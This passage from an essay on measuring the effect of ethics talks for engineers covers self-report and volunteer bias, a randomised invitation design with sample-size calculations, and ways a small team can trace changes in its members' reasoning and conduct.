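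If a course has more applicants than places, a college could get better evidence by drawing lots for the places and asking all the applicants the same questions five years later. Those who got places and those who didn't would differ at the start only by chance.

### Results that flatter the organiser

People often give the answer they think an organiser wants. In *Ethics Training Agents*, Seo, Jang and colleagues (2026) had 45 science and engineering students discuss an invented smart lens in groups of three, with three AI participants and an AI moderator. Before and after the discussion, the students rated themselves on statements such as "I can identify possible downstream consequences of technology decisions". Their scores rose by 1.43 standard deviations for awareness of ethical issues and 1.28 for reasoning about consequences. Researchers commonly call 0.8 a large effect. But the study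 had no comparison group, and the students were paid and had just spent an hour on this subject, so they could easily guess what the second questionnaire was for. Asking them to list people a different product might harm would have tested their skill instead of their opinion of it.

Another error is to compare people who accepted an invitation with people who refused. Suppose an organiser invites 100 engineers to a talk and 40 come. Six months later, 6 of the 40 have taken some new action (15 percent), compared with 3 of the other 60 (5 percent). The 40 came because they were interested or had time, and either could have led them to act without the talk, so the threefold difference doesn't show that the talk had an effect.

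Organisers also count it as a success when participants come to agree with them. In the Michigan course, 16 students answered a survey on the first and last day, and one of the clearest changes was that more of them worried about technology's effects on Americans' privacy and security. A student who studied the evidence and came to worry less would have made the course look less successful. Cech and Finelli point out that the course was optional and probably attracted students who already cared, which left less room for improvement, so a compulsory course might produce larger changes. But a compulsory course might also produce smaller changes, because students who choose a subject are more willing to learn it and to tell their teachers that they did.

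### A test for a company

A company with a few hundred engineers can avoid most of these errors by inviting people in random order. Everyone who agrees to take part starts by doing the two written tasks and reporting any recent change in their work. The company then shuffles the names by computer, invites the first half to the talks straight away, and invites the second half after the study ends. Both halves repeat the tasks after the talks and answer the question about new actions six months later. Someone who doesn't know who was invited first checks the reported actions against design documents and review records.

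The organiser has to compare everyone he invited, including people who ignored the invitation, with everyone he hasn't yet invited. If he leaves out the people who ignored it, he is again comparing volunteers with a group that includes both likely volunteers and people who would decline. Announcing an interest in large-scale risk would give away the first task, so he can at first truthfully describe the study as one about how engineers assess proposals, and explain the rest when it is over. Managers shouldn't see individual answers.

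The number of people he needs depends on how large an effect he hopes to detect. Suppose 5 percent of engineers would take some new action within six months anyway, and he wants to know whether the talks raise this to 15 percent, about the share of Gates's respondents who reported one. He accepts a 5 percent risk of seeing an effect where none exists (the significance level) and wants an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect if it does (the power). The standard formula uses 1.96 for the first requirement and 0.84 for the second:

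n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.85) ÷ (0.15 − 0.05)² ≈ 137

A common refinement gives 141, so he needs about 140 people in each group, or 280 altogether. At the expected rates, 7 people in one group and 21 in the other would take a new action. If a fifth of participants won't answer after six months, he should start with 175 in each group.

| Effect to detect | People needed in each group |
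|---|---|
| New actions rise from 5% to 25% | About 50 |
| Average mark on the written arguments rises by half a standard deviation | About 63 |
| New actions rise from 5% to 15% | About 140 |
| New actions rise from 5% to 10% | About 435 |

The bottom row can apply even if the talks have a larger effect on those who attend. If they raise the rate to 15 percent among attendees, but only half of those invited come, the rate in the invited group will be 10 percent, and the organiser would need about 870 engineers. Most companies would do better to make the written arguments their main measure and new actions a secondary one. By the same formula, McNamara and colleagues, with about 50 professionals in each group, could reliably have detected only a gap of at least about 27 percentage points, such as 40 percent against 67. Correcting for 11 tests would have made even that gap harder to detect.

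A result that isn't statistically significant therefore needs careful wording. If 15 of the 140 invited engineers took a new action and 10 of the other 140 did, the estimated effect is a rise of 3.6 percentage points, but the data are consistent with anything from a fall of 3 points to a rise of 10. The organiser could say that the talks probably didn't have a very large effect, but not that they failed.

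Invited engineers may also explain the argument to colleagues in the other group, which makes the two groups more alike and the talks seem less effective than they are. Inviting whole teams in random order reduces this problem, but the study then needs more people because members of a team tend to resemble one another.

### What a team of twelve can learn

A team of twelve is too small for this test. If six members came to the talks first and the other six waited, there would be a 38 percent chance (0.85⁶) that none of the first six took any new action, even if the talks had tripled the rate to 15 percent. The organiser can learn more by looking closely at each person.

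All twelve write down both cases about cheaper training before the first session, and again six weeks later. With each writer's permission, he compares the two versions, looking for a new reason, an answer to an objection or a mistake that no longer appears. Someone who wrote "it's all hype" in January might be just as sceptical in March but have thought her view through, writing that a model trained for two million dollars will be too weak to do damage and naming the test result that would prove her wrong.

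He can also trace each change in conduct back to its cause. Suppose the training-cost engineer's design document now has a line about who else could use her method. The document's editing history shows when the line appeared, and she can say what prompted it. If she had promised it to a tester before the first talk, the talks didn't cause it. If she wrote it the day after an argument over lunch, the talks probably contributed, though a news story that week could also have prompted it. He should then ask the tester whether the line was useful.

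Old design reviews provide a rough baseline. A colleague from another team could read the last ten reviews before the talks and the first ten after them, with the dates hidden, and count how often someone raised an effect that reached beyond the company's customers. If the team has added a standing question about wider effects to its reviews, answers to it don't count, because the question prompted them.

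It also helps to ask people who meant to act and didn't what stopped them. One may have run out of time before a launch, another may not have known whom to send an estimate to, and a third may have heard from her manager that it wasn't her job. If most of the team can explain both cases well but nobody has found an afternoon to act on them, the organiser should ask the manager for that time before booking another speaker.
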